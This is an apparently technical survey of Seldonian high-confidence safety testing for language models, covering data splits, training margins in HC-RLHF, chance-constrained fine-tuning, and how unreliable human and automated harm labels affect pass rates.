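The Seldonian Toolkit's documentation describes how to plot the solution rate and failure rate against the amount of data. The solution rate is the share of runs that return a model, and the failure rate is the chance that the algorithm returns a model that breaks the constraint. Researchers estimate both rates by running the algorithm many times at each data size. When they have only one dataset, they draw random samples from it with replacement and treat the original as the whole population.

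The 2019 *Science* paper used this method on data from 43,303 students in Brazil to predict, from nine entrance exam scores, whether a student would have a grade average of at least 3.0. It tested five definitions of fairness between men and women separately, each with δ = 0.05. One of them, demographic parity, required the shares of men and women with a positive prediction to differ by at most 0.2.

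The Seldonian Toolkit's *Predicting student GPAs from application materials with fairness guarantees* repeated the experiment with 50 runs per data size instead of the original 250. For every fairness definition, the Seldonian method needed more data than the alternatives to return a model, and its solution rate then rose to 1 as the data increased. It was the only method that met the constraints at every data size. The alternatives returned models from very small samples, but many of those models were unfair. The repeat needed slightly less data than the original, probably because it searched for candidates differently. With 50 runs, a measured solution rate near 90% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so small differences between such curves may be due to chance.

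Developers of a language model can plot a similar curve without retraining. They take an earlier model's scores on a few thousand candidate prompts, draw many samples of each size, and count how often the upper bound falls below the threshold. This uses the real distribution of scores instead of a normal approximation. But it can't include severe responses missing from the original scores, so it may be too optimistic when such responses are rare.

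### Dividing the data between training and testing

Every example in the safety data is one fewer for training. The split varies widely in published work. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues used a fifth of the data for training and four fifths for the test, and they used the same split for the regression algorithms in the 2017 preprint. The Toolkit's diabetes tutorial uses equal halves. In one experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, Chittepu and colleagues had a training set of 72,000 examples and reserved 4,000 for the test, about one in twenty.

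None of these sources derives its split between candidate and safety data from a theory of the best split. Such a theory would be hard to derive because the chance of passing depends on Δ√m. More safety data raises √m at a known rate, but the rate at which more candidate data raises Δ depends on the model, the training method and the task.

Suppose a team has 10,000 examples and δ is 0.1. With unlimited candidate data, training would reach a margin of 0.05σ, but with n examples the margin is smaller by 1.5σ/√n. The chance of passing is then 58% if a fifth of the data goes to training, 77% if half does, and 58% if four fifths does. If training is more efficient and the margin is smaller by only 0.5σ/√n, these chances become 99%, 96% and 76%, so the best of these three splits now gives more data to the test. The team therefore needs to know how quickly its training improves with more data to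 choose the best split.

*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of splitting simulated data between learning a policy and testing it. The algorithm had to choose one of 2,500 policies and show that it did not worsen guardrail outcomes. It returned a new policy in 51% of runs when a quarter of the data went to learning, 40% when half did, and 21% when three quarters did. In this problem, a quarter of the data was enough to find a good policy, so the rest was more useful for testing.

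The result may not hold when differences between policies are small relative to the noise. Part of the margin by which a policy looks safe on the learning data is then due to chance and does not carry over to the test data. Cho and colleagues saw this in an experiment on choosing which users of a consumer technology company should receive text messages. The aim was to keep more users without raising the cost too much. With 2,949 possible policies, about 12,000 observations and bounds valid at any sample size, none of the standard methods returned a new policy in more than 34% of runs.

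Their own method raised this to 99%. It uses all the data for both steps, but adds random noise to the choice of policies so that no single observation can affect the choice much. It then widens the confidence bounds to cover the remaining influence. On the simulated data above, it succeeded in only 20% of runs, so it isn't a general replacement for splitting. It also needs a finite list of policies fixed in advance, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have.

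The approximate bounds can also be unreliable when the test uses very little data. In the text-message experiment, when there were 500 observations or fewer and three quarters of them were used for learning, up to 44% of the new policies that the algorithm returned broke a constraint. The permitted failure probability was 10%, though that limit applies to all runs, including those that return no new policy. Cho and colleagues attribute the high rate to using large-sample bounds on small samples.

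Splitting the data between training and the safety test is often easier for language models. If a cost model scores the responses, the test needs only prompts and computing time, and developers may be able to collect more prompts cheaply. The 4,000 examples that Chittepu and colleagues reserved give a candidate with a margin of 0.04σ a 90% chance of passing when δ = 0.1. Moving another 12,000 from training to the test would halve the required margin and still leave 60,000 for training. The trade-off is harder when people have to label every response.

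### Several constraints at once

A candidate that has to meet several limits must pass every test in the same run. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of five tests and the results are independent, it passes all five only 59% of the time. With ten tests, the chance is 35%. Results on the same responses are often positively correlated, which raises the overall chance, but it can never exceed the chance of passing the hardest test.

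To restore a 90% overall chance of passing five independent tests, the candidate must have about a 98% chance of passing each one. With δ = 0.1, this raises the first factor in the sample-size formula from 6.6 to 11, so the safety data must grow by about two thirds. This assumes that the candidate has the same margin on every limit. If one margin is half the size of the others, that limit will largely determine how much data is needed.

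A single candidate that must pass every test doesn't need a smaller δ for each. Developers do have to divide δ if they want to choose among several candidates after seeing the safety results, or to claim that all the bounds hold at once. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which concerns models that suggest clinical actions, does both. Its method tests how often each policy's set of suggestions includes the right answer, and tests each policy for harm in each patient group. It divides δ equally among all tests of all policies.

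Testing ten policies on four patient groups and on all patients together requires 50 tests. Dividing a total error probability of 0.05 equally among them leaves 0.001 for each. Showing that the rate of harm is below 1% then takes 688 cases with no harm, compared with 299 for a single test. The number of cases required grows slowly with the number of tests, so dividing the error probability among a few finished candidates may be practical.

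A constraint on a small category requires a larger safety set, because only the prompts in that category count. Suppose 5% of a set of 4,000 safety prompts concern self-harm, and the developers want to show a harmful rate below 1% on those prompts with 95% confidence. They need at least 299 relevant prompts but have only 200, so every candidate will fail, even one that never gives a harmful response. They can avoid this by collecting extra prompts for the category and testing that category separately.

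## Training a candidate that can pass the test

To pass the safety test reliably, a candidate must be below the threshold by some margin, and training has to create that margin. Ordinary constrained training tends to leave none. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on some prompts, so maximising helpfulness within a harm limit usually uses up any slack and produces a model right at the limit.

### Why just meeting the limit is not enough

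Suppose training requires only that average harm on the candidate data be at or below τ. The finished candidate's average harm on those prompts is then almost exactly τ. On new prompts its average could fall on either side of τ, and the safety test adds an allowance for chance to that average. With δ = 0.1 and 60% of the data in the safety test, such a candidate passes only about 21% of the time, as calculated below.

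The search makes things worse because it favours versions of the model that score well on the candidate data partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to the safety data.

An obvious remedy is to predict the result of the safety test during training. UMass Amherst does this by applying the test's own formula to the candidate data, while using the size of the safety data to set the width of the allowance. The prediction worked well when the objective and the constraint were aligned. When they conflicted, it was over-confident, probably because of overfitting, so the tutorial doubles the width:

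Z̄ + 2 × t × s/√m ≤ τ

Z̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the scores on the candidate data, and m is the number of examples in the safety data. Only the training constraint has the factor of 2. The final test uses the undoubled width, so the doubling does not affect the guarantee.

UMass' *Candidate Selection* shows how to run the search with an optimiser that cannot handle constraints. If the code predicts that a model will fail the test, it gives the model a score of −100,000 minus the amount by which the predicted bound exceeds the limit. The large penalty rules out these models, and subtracting the excess steers the search toward models closer to passing.

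Another page of the tutorial calls the doubling "a hack", and UMass lists a more principled replacement among the open problems.

### A solution rate that stops rising

The tutorial tests the doubled width on a deliberately awkward problem, which UMass' *Coding Environment Setup* defines. The task is to predict Y from X, where Y equals X plus random noise with variance 1. The best possible line has a mean squared error of 1, but the constraints require an error between 1.25 and 2.0, with δ = 0.1 for each limit. The objective is still to minimize the error, which pushes every candidate against the lower limit.

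UMass' *Plotting* reports 1,000 trials at each of 12 dataset sizes, doubling from 32 points to 65,536. The algorithm returned no solutions from the smallest datasets. With fewer than about 400 points, the doubled widths leave no error level that satisfies both limits. The solution rate rose with more data but levelled off at around 80%. The failure rate never exceeded 0.5%.

With 65,536 data points, the procedure still fails to find a solution in one run out of five, even though acceptable lines exist. The tutorial doesn't explain the plateau, but a short calculation does. Let w be the width that the test adds, which is about zσ/√m_s, where m_s is the size of the safety data and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Let m_c be the size of the candidate data. As before, z is 1.28 for δ = 0.1.

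1. Training demands an average at least c × w below the limit on the candidate data. The objective pushes the other way, so the candidate ends up exactly c × w below.
2. To pass, the candidate needs an average at least w below the limit on the safety data. It can therefore do worse there than on the candidate data by up to (c − 1) × w.
3. The two averages come from separate samples, so they differ by chance. The difference has a standard deviation of (σ/√m_s) × √(1 + m_s/m_c).
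4. Dividing the room in step 2 by this standard deviation gives

chance of passing ≈ Φ((c − 1)z / √(1 + m_s/m_c))

The amount of data cancels out of the formula, leaving only the ratio of the two parts. More data makes the test more precise, but the margin left in training shrinks proportionally. The tutorial puts 40% of its data into training and 60% into the test, a split UMass describes as arbitrary. With this split and c = 2, the formula gives 0.79, which matches the observed plateau.

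The table shows the chance of passing for other values of c and other splits, with δ = 0.1.

| Width demanded in training (c) | 40% training, 60% test | Equal halves | 95% training, 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average only) | 21% | 18% | 11% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 79% | 82% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Doubling the width gives at most a 1 − δ, or 90%, chance of passing, even with unlimited candidate data. Tripling it brings that chance close to 100%. Developers can also solve the formula for c, which should be about 3.0 for a 95% chance of passing with the tutorial's split.

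By the same calculation, about 2% of the tutorial's candidates can be expected to break the constraint, while the test rejects about 21%. More than nine in ten of the rejected candidates are therefore within the limit and fail only because their margin is too small.

The formula assumes that luck on the candidate data is as likely to hurt as to help. This is reasonable for a line with two adjustable numbers, but a language model has billions. If training overfits the candidate prompts, the chance of passing will be lower than the table shows.

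### When the solution rate does tend to one

Some Seldonian algorithms provably avoid the plateau. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) developed one for decisions such as lending, where a classifier that looks fair today can leave a group worse off years later. They proved that if a fair model exists, the probability that their algorithm returns a fair model approaches 1 as the amount of data grows, a property they call consistency.

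The proof assumes that some model beats the fairness limit by more than a fixed margin. The test's width shrinks as data accumulate, so a candidate that stays a fixed distance below the limit will eventually pass almost every time. The tutorial's algorithm doesn't keep a fixed distance, because its training margin shrinks as fast as the test's width.

UMass lists the consistency of the tutorial's algorithm as an open question. The calculation above suggests the algorithm is not consistent, at least when the objective pushes the candidate against a limit. Letting c grow slowly with the amount of data should fix this. The margin would still shrink toward zero, but more slowly than the test's width.

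A smaller margin allows better performance. In the tutorial, where the error must be at least 1.25, doubling the width of the confidence interval forces the error up to roughly 1.45 with 1,024 data points, but only to about 1.27 with 65,536.

### How HC-RLHF creates margin

HC-RLHF adapts this approach to language models. Chittepu and colleagues require the candidate to satisfy

Z̄ + K × s ≤ τ

during training, where Z̄ and s are now the average and standard deviation of the harm scores of the model's latest responses. The multiplier K has two parts:

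K = 4 × t/√B + 2 × t/√m

The first part allows for noise in the average over each training step's small batch of B responses. The second part is the tutorial's doubled width for a safety test on m prompts. Each t is the Student's t multiplier for its own sample size. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 because they balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice, not because a theory predicted them.

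With δ = 0.1, a batch of 32 and 4,000 safety prompts, the first part is 0.93 and the second 0.04, so training adds about K = 0.97 standard deviations, while the final test adds only 0.02. If harm scores have a standard deviation of 5 and the threshold is 0, training pushes the average down to about −4.8, even though a candidate averaging −0.10 on the safety prompts would pass the test. This corresponds to a c of about 48 in the table above.

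The right value of B is debatable. Chittepu and colleagues trained on four GPUs with 32 responses on each, so B could also be 128, which would make K about 0.50. The average and standard deviation used in training come from the latest 256 scores on each GPU, or 1,024 in all, and setting B to 1,024 would make K about 0.20. Some of those scores come from slightly earlier versions of the model, which is a reason for caution, but the margin at K = 0.97 is far larger than the sampling noise requires.

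To train under this constraint, HC-RLHF combines it with the reward in a single expression, called a Lagrangian:

average reward − λ × (Z̄ + K × s − τ)

The reward includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The weight λ sets how strongly harm is penalized. Training alternates between updating the model to increase the expression and adjusting λ, which rises while the model breaks the constraint and falls toward zero when the model satisfies it with room to spare. This means developers don't have to guess the right weight in advance.

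The standard deviation describes a whole set of responses, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each one. Differentiating the expression gives that score, which the paper calls an augmented reward:

R = r − λC − λK × (C² − 2C̄C) / (2s)

Here r is the response's reward after the drift penalty, C is its harm score, and C̄ is the average harm score. The last line of the published derivation divides by C̄, but the preceding steps correctly divide by the standard deviation, s. The average harm score is often negative, and in those cases an implementation that follows the last line would reward variation instead of penalising it.

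Apart from a constant, the last term penalises the squared distance between a response's harm score and the average. With K = 0.97, a response two standard deviations more harmful than average has a total penalty, relative to an average response, almost twice what its harm score alone would give. For a response two standard deviations safer than average, the squared-distance penalty almost cancels the benefit of the lower harm score. Penalising unusually safe responses in this way is a drawback of using the standard deviation.

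The model then generates two responses to each prompt. Each response's augmented reward serves as the baseline for the other, so the update makes the response with the higher reward more likely and the other less likely. This technique, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, avoids training another network to estimate the baseline.

### What the HC-RLHF experiments show

In the 30 runs on resampled datasets described earlier, every candidate passed the test, and Chittepu and colleagues found none over the limit when they checked on a large held-out dataset. The large margin explains this well, because if scores were roughly normal, a candidate that really is 0.97 standard deviations below the threshold would pass nine times out of ten with only about ten safety prompts.

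Thirty runs without a failure can show, at best, with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 10%, which is barely enough to support a guarantee with δ = 0.1. The runs also used bootstrap resamples of the same original data, so they probably varied less than runs on 30 freshly collected datasets would.

A more basic limitation is that none of the 30 candidates was over the limit, so the safety test had no failures to prevent. The same procedure without the test would have had the same perfect record. The experiment is good evidence that the strict training constraint produces safe models at this threshold, but almost no evidence of how well the test catches unsafe ones. Repeating it with a much smaller K, so that some candidates ended up near or above the threshold, would be more informative.

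In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, once with each method at increasingly strict thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. This is expected, since Safe RLHF aims for the threshold itself and HC-RLHF aims well below it, but single runs can't establish a failure rate for either method.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the standard deviation term is worth its complexity. A team could instead run ordinary Safe RLHF with a training threshold several points stricter than the one it plans to use in the test. This might work about as well, but the paper doesn't try it.

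HC-RLHF's models were also more helpful, which is surprising given the stricter constraint. GPT-4o-mini compared the Llama models trained with the two methods on 100 unseen prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful 55% of the time and Safe RLHF's 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar, at 57% against 29% for helpfulness and 49% against 33% for harmlessness. When both responses were safe, the reward model used in training scored HC-RLHF's higher 70% of the time with Llama and 92% with Qwen.

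With the same objective and a perfect optimiser, tightening a constraint to add margin can lower the best achievable reward but can't raise it. The improvement in these results must therefore come from something other than the margin. HC-RLHF's leave-one-out updates may have optimised the reward better than the method in the Safe RLHF code. Chance may also have contributed, since the comparisons appear to use one trained model per method.

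### Constraining the tail or every example

HC-RLHF trains the candidate to meet the safety limit on average, with some margin. Two methods from 2026 instead control how many individual examples go wrong, or how badly. Neither includes a statistical test on held-out data before release.

*Beyond Average Safety* deals with fine-tuning that erodes safety training a model already has. The developers supply prompts paired with safe answers. For each pair, the method measures how much the log-probability of the safe answer has dropped since fine-tuning began. In the main experiments, at most 5% of the pairs may have a drop of more than 0.1.

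A small change to the model usually leaves the number of violations unchanged, so the count doesn't show an optimiser which way to adjust the model. The method therefore replaces the count with a ramp that rises with the size of the drop. A pair with no drop adds 0, a drop of 0.1 adds 1, and a drop of 0.2 adds 2. Each violation adds at least 1, so the total is at least as large as the true count, and keeping the ramp's average below 0.05 keeps the share of violations below 5%.

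At each step, the method computes the ordinary fine-tuning update. It corrects the update only if it would push the ramp's average up too fast, and it makes the smallest correction that prevents this. Small batches make the measurements noisy, so the paper suggests adding a buffer to the constraint, another form of margin. The extra computation roughly doubles the time per step.

In the experiments, half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful responses, mixed in to simulate an attack. The table gives results for Qwen-3.5-4B on judging the sentiment of film reviews and solving school mathematics problems. An automatic classifier judged the harmfulness of the model's responses to 700 separate harmful prompts.

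| Model | Harmful responses after sentiment task | Sentiment accuracy | Harmful responses after mathematics task | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning on the task | 35% | 94% | 35% | 17% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55% | 97% | 64% | 63% |
| With the chance constraint | 34% | 96% | 36% | 27% |

The constraint prevented nearly all of the added harm. It lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on sentiment, but on mathematics it erased most of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. The loss of accuracy evidently depends on how strongly the task and the constraint conflict. It also varies between models. With the larger Qwen-3.5-9B, mathematics accuracy was 33% with the constraint and 30% with ordinary fine-tuning.

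The constraint's 5% limit on violations was a poor guide to the harm users would see. On the sentiment task, changing the limit from 1% to 20% left the rate of harmful responses between 30% and 32%. The constraint concerns the probability of stored safe answers, whereas the classifier judged the responses the model generated. A safety test on generated responses would remove this mismatch, but these candidates would struggle to pass one that required them to be no more harmful than the model before fine-tuning. Their harm rates differ from that model's by only about one percentage point, which is far too small a difference to establish with 700 prompts.

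*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) imposes a limit on every training example. An average constraint has one multiplier λ for all examples, whereas this method gives each example its own, which rises while the example violates its limit and falls when it doesn't. Training therefore concentrates on the difficult examples instead of making easy ones safer. An added penalty on squared violations makes the optimisation more reliable for neural networks.

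The safety experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that was helpful but unsafe. The constraints required the model to refuse every unsafe prompt with high probability and every safe prompt with low probability. The second requirement matters because a model that refuses everything would satisfy the first. Within those limits, training kept the model as close as possible to the helpful original.

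With individual limits, the constraint value averaged 0.09 over the worst 5% of test examples, compared with 0.31 with an average constraint. The model trained with individual limits also stayed closer to the original. Both methods could produce a model that refused all unsafe test prompts, but the win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests helpfulness on ordinary instructions, fell by 5% with individual limits and by 9% with average constraints.

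Tightening an average constraint didn't have the same effect. When Hounie and colleagues tried this on a different task, ranking search results, the typical example improved but the large violations remained. Developers who care about rare, severe responses should therefore constrain them directly rather than rely on a tighter average constraint.

Some examples may be mislabelled or impossible to satisfy, so the method can also relax individual limits for a penalty. This gives an unusually direct measure of the trade-off between safety and closeness to the helpful original model. With strict limits, a separate cost model classified 96% of responses to a set of safety prompts as harmless. With two increasingly loose settings, that share fell to 77% and then 60%, while the model's distance from the original shrank each time, by roughly half overall.

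Hounie and colleagues observed that the limits held on new data, but they derived no bound on how often the limits would fail. The chance-constrained method also lacks such a bound, because its 5% limit applies to the safety examples used in training. A Seldonian procedure works with any way of training the candidate, so developers could use either method and then run the safety test on fresh prompts. This would combine better control of the tail with a guarantee, provided the test also measures the tail.

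### How much margin to ask for

If the training margin is too small, the candidate fails the test and the whole run is wasted, but a margin larger than necessary makes the candidates that pass less helpful. The calculation behind the tutorial's plateau suggests that the statistical test alone needs only a small margin. With 4,000 safety prompts and a standard deviation of 5, three test widths equal 0.30 points of harm score, whereas HC-RLHF's training constraint requires a margin of about 4.8 points.

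Some of the extra margin allows for overfitting and noisy batches, but developers can measure those problems instead of guessing. They can hold out part of the candidate data, say 8,000 prompts, from the weight updates. Scoring a finished model on these prompts gives a fair estimate of its true average. If the estimate is −0.30 and the threshold is 0, the model has about a 98% chance of passing. The developers can repeat this for several versions of the model and submit the most helpful one with enough margin. Choosing among many versions makes the chosen model's estimate somewhat optimistic, so they should require a little more margin than the formula gives. The guarantee still holds because none of these steps use the safety data.

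A larger margin can still be worthwhile for reasons other than passing the test. In the earlier example, a rise in jailbreak attempts from 1% to 3% of prompts increased average harm by about 0.4 points, more than a margin of 0.30 could absorb. Developers who want protection against such changes would do better to lower the threshold τ than to increase K. The safety test checks whether a candidate meets τ, not whether it achieved the margin set by K, so lowering τ brings the extra protection within the guarantee.

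## Dealing with conflicting and unreliable safety labels

The calculations so far assumed that the harm scores were correct. Those scores come from human judgements, either directly or through a cost model or automated judge, and the judgements can conflict. An annotator may have to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single answer, and two annotators may disagree about whether a response is harmful. Developers may also set limits that no model can meet at the same time, such as refusing every unsafe prompt and never refusing a safe one that sounds dangerous. All three problems can cause a good candidate to be rejected, and label errors can also let a harmful one pass.

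### Asking about helpfulness and harm separately

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and another offers a well-organised plan. An annotator asked to pick the better response might choose the plan because it answers the question or the refusal because it is safe. A harm score trained on such choices mixes helpfulness with safety. It may be low for a detailed, harmful plan, which helps an unsafe candidate pass, and high for a curt but harmless reply, which can make a candidate that gives many such replies fail.

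Safe RLHF asks annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They first mark each response as safe or unsafe, taking the prompt into account. A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. Annotators then rank responses to the same prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness.

To test the separation of helpfulness and safety labels, Dai and colleagues also asked annotators for a single overall preference between responses from the first round of training. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on that question, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Researchers who checked a tenth of the labels agreed with the annotators at least 90% of the time on the separate questions, but less than 80% of the time on the single one. A model trained on the single preference became more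 helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which describes a later dataset of this kind, also reports better results from separate labels.

Even with separate questions, agreement on safety is low. Random choices between two responses would agree half the time.

The cost model learns from both the rankings and the safe/unsafe labels. For a pair in which annotators consider response A more harmful than response B, the training loss is

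−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A × C(A)) − log σ(s_B × C(B))

C is the harm score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The label s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term falls as A's score rises above B's. The other two fall as unsafe responses score further above zero and safe ones further below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary response that lies on the boundary and scores 0.

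A cost model trained on data from all three rounds of Safe RLHF gave 85.83% of test responses a score with the correct sign and ranked 70.44% of pairs in the same order as the annotators. The preprint *Safe RLHF* (2023) lists a training threshold of 0 only for the first round, and −3 for the next two.

### A harm score without a fixed zero

In HC-RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues use only the first term, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Without the label terms, the zero point is arbitrary, as noted earlier, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change how well the model fits the comparisons. If one cost model gives a candidate an average score of +0.5, another that fits the comparisons equally well could give it −0.5. With a threshold of 0 and plenty of safety data, the candidate would almost certainly fail under the first model and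 pass under the second.

The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. Scores could be 3 points too high on medical questions and 3 points too low on questions about weapons, and the comparisons would not reveal it. A neural network is unlikely to end up with a random constant for each prompt, since it learns patterns that apply across prompts. But the data don't rule such constants out, and the average harm score depends on them.

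Safe RLHF added a penalty on very large scores for stability, and this penalty would favour one value of the constant. Without safety labels, though, it would place zero near the average score of the training responses, however harmful those responses are.

Developers can fix the cost model's zero by restoring the label terms. If they already have a cost model, they can ask people to label a few hundred responses from the candidate data and find the score at which about half are labeled harmful. Moving the threshold to that score corrects an offset that is the same for all prompts, but not one that varies between prompts. The limit relative to the base model, described earlier, avoids both problems because the offsets cancel. They also cancel in the comparison between HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF, so that comparison remains informative, but the claim that either model is safe at τ = 0 requires checking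 the cost model's zero.

### Can rankings override safety labels?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Bradley–Terry cost models can misclassify responses even when the loss includes terms for the safety labels. Suppose annotators label two responses safe but rank the second as slightly more harmful. The ranking pushes the second response's score up, while its label pushes the score below zero. A prompt with K responses has K labels but K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so Pandit and colleagues expect the rankings to outweigh the labels as K grows. In their example, the first response scores −0.9. With five responses, there are two comparisons per label, and the best-fitting score for the second response is about +0.1, so the model would classify a safe response as unsafe.

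Safe RLHF's published loss, unlike this example, includes both responses' labels in every pair, so the second response's label counts as often as its comparisons do. Its best-fitting score then satisfies σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C), which gives C = −0.45, so the response is still scored as safe. More comparisons don't change this, as long as the safer responses also score below zero. The objection would apply to an implementation that counted each label only once, and it applies fully to HC-RLHF's cost model, which has no labels to counteract the rankings.

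Pandit and colleagues have stronger evidence for a different complaint, that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. When a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, the cost model rates a response unsafe even though it only says this isn't possible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. In a test of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, people confirmed at least 714 as safe. The cost model rated only 94 as safe, and people agreed on 86 of those, so it wrongly flagged at least 88% of the safe responses. With such a cost model, a limit on the share of flagged responses would reject almost any candidate.

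That result is hard to reconcile with the roughly 86% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured. Pandit and colleagues used their own prompts and a different labelling rule, under which any information with a possible harmful use is unsafe. The gap suggests that developers should measure a cost model's accuracy on their own prompts before relying on it.

Their replacement is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, without any rankings. It raised far fewer false alarms, but people judged 72 of the 786 responses it rated safe to be harmful. A safety test that relied on this classifier would count those 72 as safe. A classifier may also be less useful for training. When Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's output as the harm score, training reduced harm much less efficiently than with their cost model. A team could use one model to guide training and another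 for the safety test, since the guarantee does not depend on how the candidate was trained.

### How often annotators disagree

Restoring safety labels helps only if the labels are reliable. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to label responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Every pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the responses. People disagree about as often. *CourtGuard* (2026) cites 81.68% agreement among the annotators who labelled BeaverTails. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark that deliberately includes borderline responses, individual annotators agreed with the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time.

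Individual annotators also rate equivalent prompts inconsistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Across prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

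These inconsistencies would not average out. Annotators with above-median consistency gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher than the rest, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If the consistent annotators are right, a test that uses everyone's labels will underestimate harm and may pass candidates that it should reject. But an annotator can be perfectly consistent without being accurate, for example by rating every prompt 100, so part of the difference in ratings may come from how Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency.

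Using expert raters doesn't necessarily make labels reliable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot responses about mental health on eight factors. Their agreement was measured using the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when ratings mainly reflect differences between responses, and close to 0 when they mainly reflect random error and differences between raters. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum acceptable.

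The three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where errors are most dangerous. Their average ratings differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another emphasised keeping the user engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural context. Three raters are too few to show how psychiatrists in general would disagree. Still, the differences were systematic, so collecting more ratings from the same three people would not remove them.

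### How the rule for combining labels can decide the result

Developers have to turn conflicting labels into one number for the safety test. Suppose 0.5% of a candidate's responses are clearly harmful, and every annotator flags them. Another 6% are borderline, and each annotator has an independent 20% chance of flagging one. Nobody flags the remaining 93.5%. The table shows the average harm rate under each rule for combining labels, where the limit is 1%.

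| Rule | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|
| One annotator per response | 1.70% |
| Harmful if any of three annotators flags it | 3.43% |
| Harmful if at least two of three flag it | 1.12% |
| Harmful if at least three of five flag it | 0.85% |
| Discard responses on which three annotators disagree | 0.56% |

With enough data, the candidate passes under the last two rules and fails under the others, even though its responses are the same. The right rule depends on what the developers mean by harm. They have to choose it before seeing the results, for the same reason they have to choose the statistical bound in advance.

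### The arithmetic of an imperfect judge

An automated judge can label thousands of responses cheaply, but it makes mistakes of its own. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 2% of safe ones. For a candidate with a true harm rate of 0.5%, the share of flagged responses is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 99.5% = 2.44%

This candidate has practically no chance of passing a test that compares the flagged share with a 1% limit, and more data only makes rejection more certain. Even a candidate that never gave a harmful response would fail, because the judge would flag 2% of its responses.

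A judge that misses harmful responses causes the opposite error. If it flags 60% of harmful responses and no safe ones, it will flag only 0.9% of responses from a candidate with a true harm rate of 1.5%. Given enough data, that candidate will nearly always pass a 1% limit that it actually exceeds. A small δ does not prevent this, because the upper bound applies to the rate of flagged responses rather than the true harm rate.

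Developers who know the judge's error rates can convert the limit into one on the flagged share. With the first judge, a candidate exactly at the 1% limit would have a flagged share of 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.88%, so the test should check whether the flagged share is below 2.88%.

The correction makes the test valid but needs more data, because the gap between the candidate and the limit shrinks from 0.5 to 0.44 percentage points and false alarms add random variation. With δ = 0.05, a 90% chance of passing requires about 11,500 judged responses, compared with about 2,600 if the labels were perfect.

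### Estimating the judge's errors

In practice, developers have to estimate the judge's error rates, and those estimates are uncertain too. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in four steps.

1. People label a small sample of the model's responses.
2. The judge labels the same sample. Comparing the two sets of labels gives an estimate of a, the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and f, the share of safe ones that it flags.
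3. The developers use these estimates to convert the limit τ into a limit L on the flagged share, where L = aτ + f(1 − τ).
4. The judge labels a much larger sample, and the model passes only if the flagged share is below L by an allowance for chance.

For δ = 0.05, the allowance is

1.645 × √( L(1 − L)/n + τ² × a(1 − a)/h + (1 − τ)² × f(1 − f)/k )

Here n is the number of responses in the larger sample, and h and k are the numbers of harmful and safe responses in the human-labelled sample. The first term under the square root accounts for random variation in the larger sample, and the other two account for uncertainty about a and f.

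In the example above, most of the uncertainty comes from f. Even with unlimited judged responses, a 90% chance of passing takes about 9,300 human labels. Testing the human labels directly, without a judge, takes only about 2,600. The condition Feng and colleagues derive for when a judge helps also favors direct testing. Under that condition, a judge that catches 90% of harm is worth using here only if it flags fewer than about 0.22% of safe responses, or one in 450.

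The experiments covered two datasets of toxic comments and the responses of Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to prompts from the Safe RLHF data. The method kept the rate of wrong passes at around the permitted 5%. With accurate judges, it rejected fewer acceptable models than a test on the human labels alone, but with poor judges it could reject more. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than this method. It corrects the judge's average in the large sample using the average difference between human and judge labels in the small one. None of the practical methods matched a test given the judge's true error rates.

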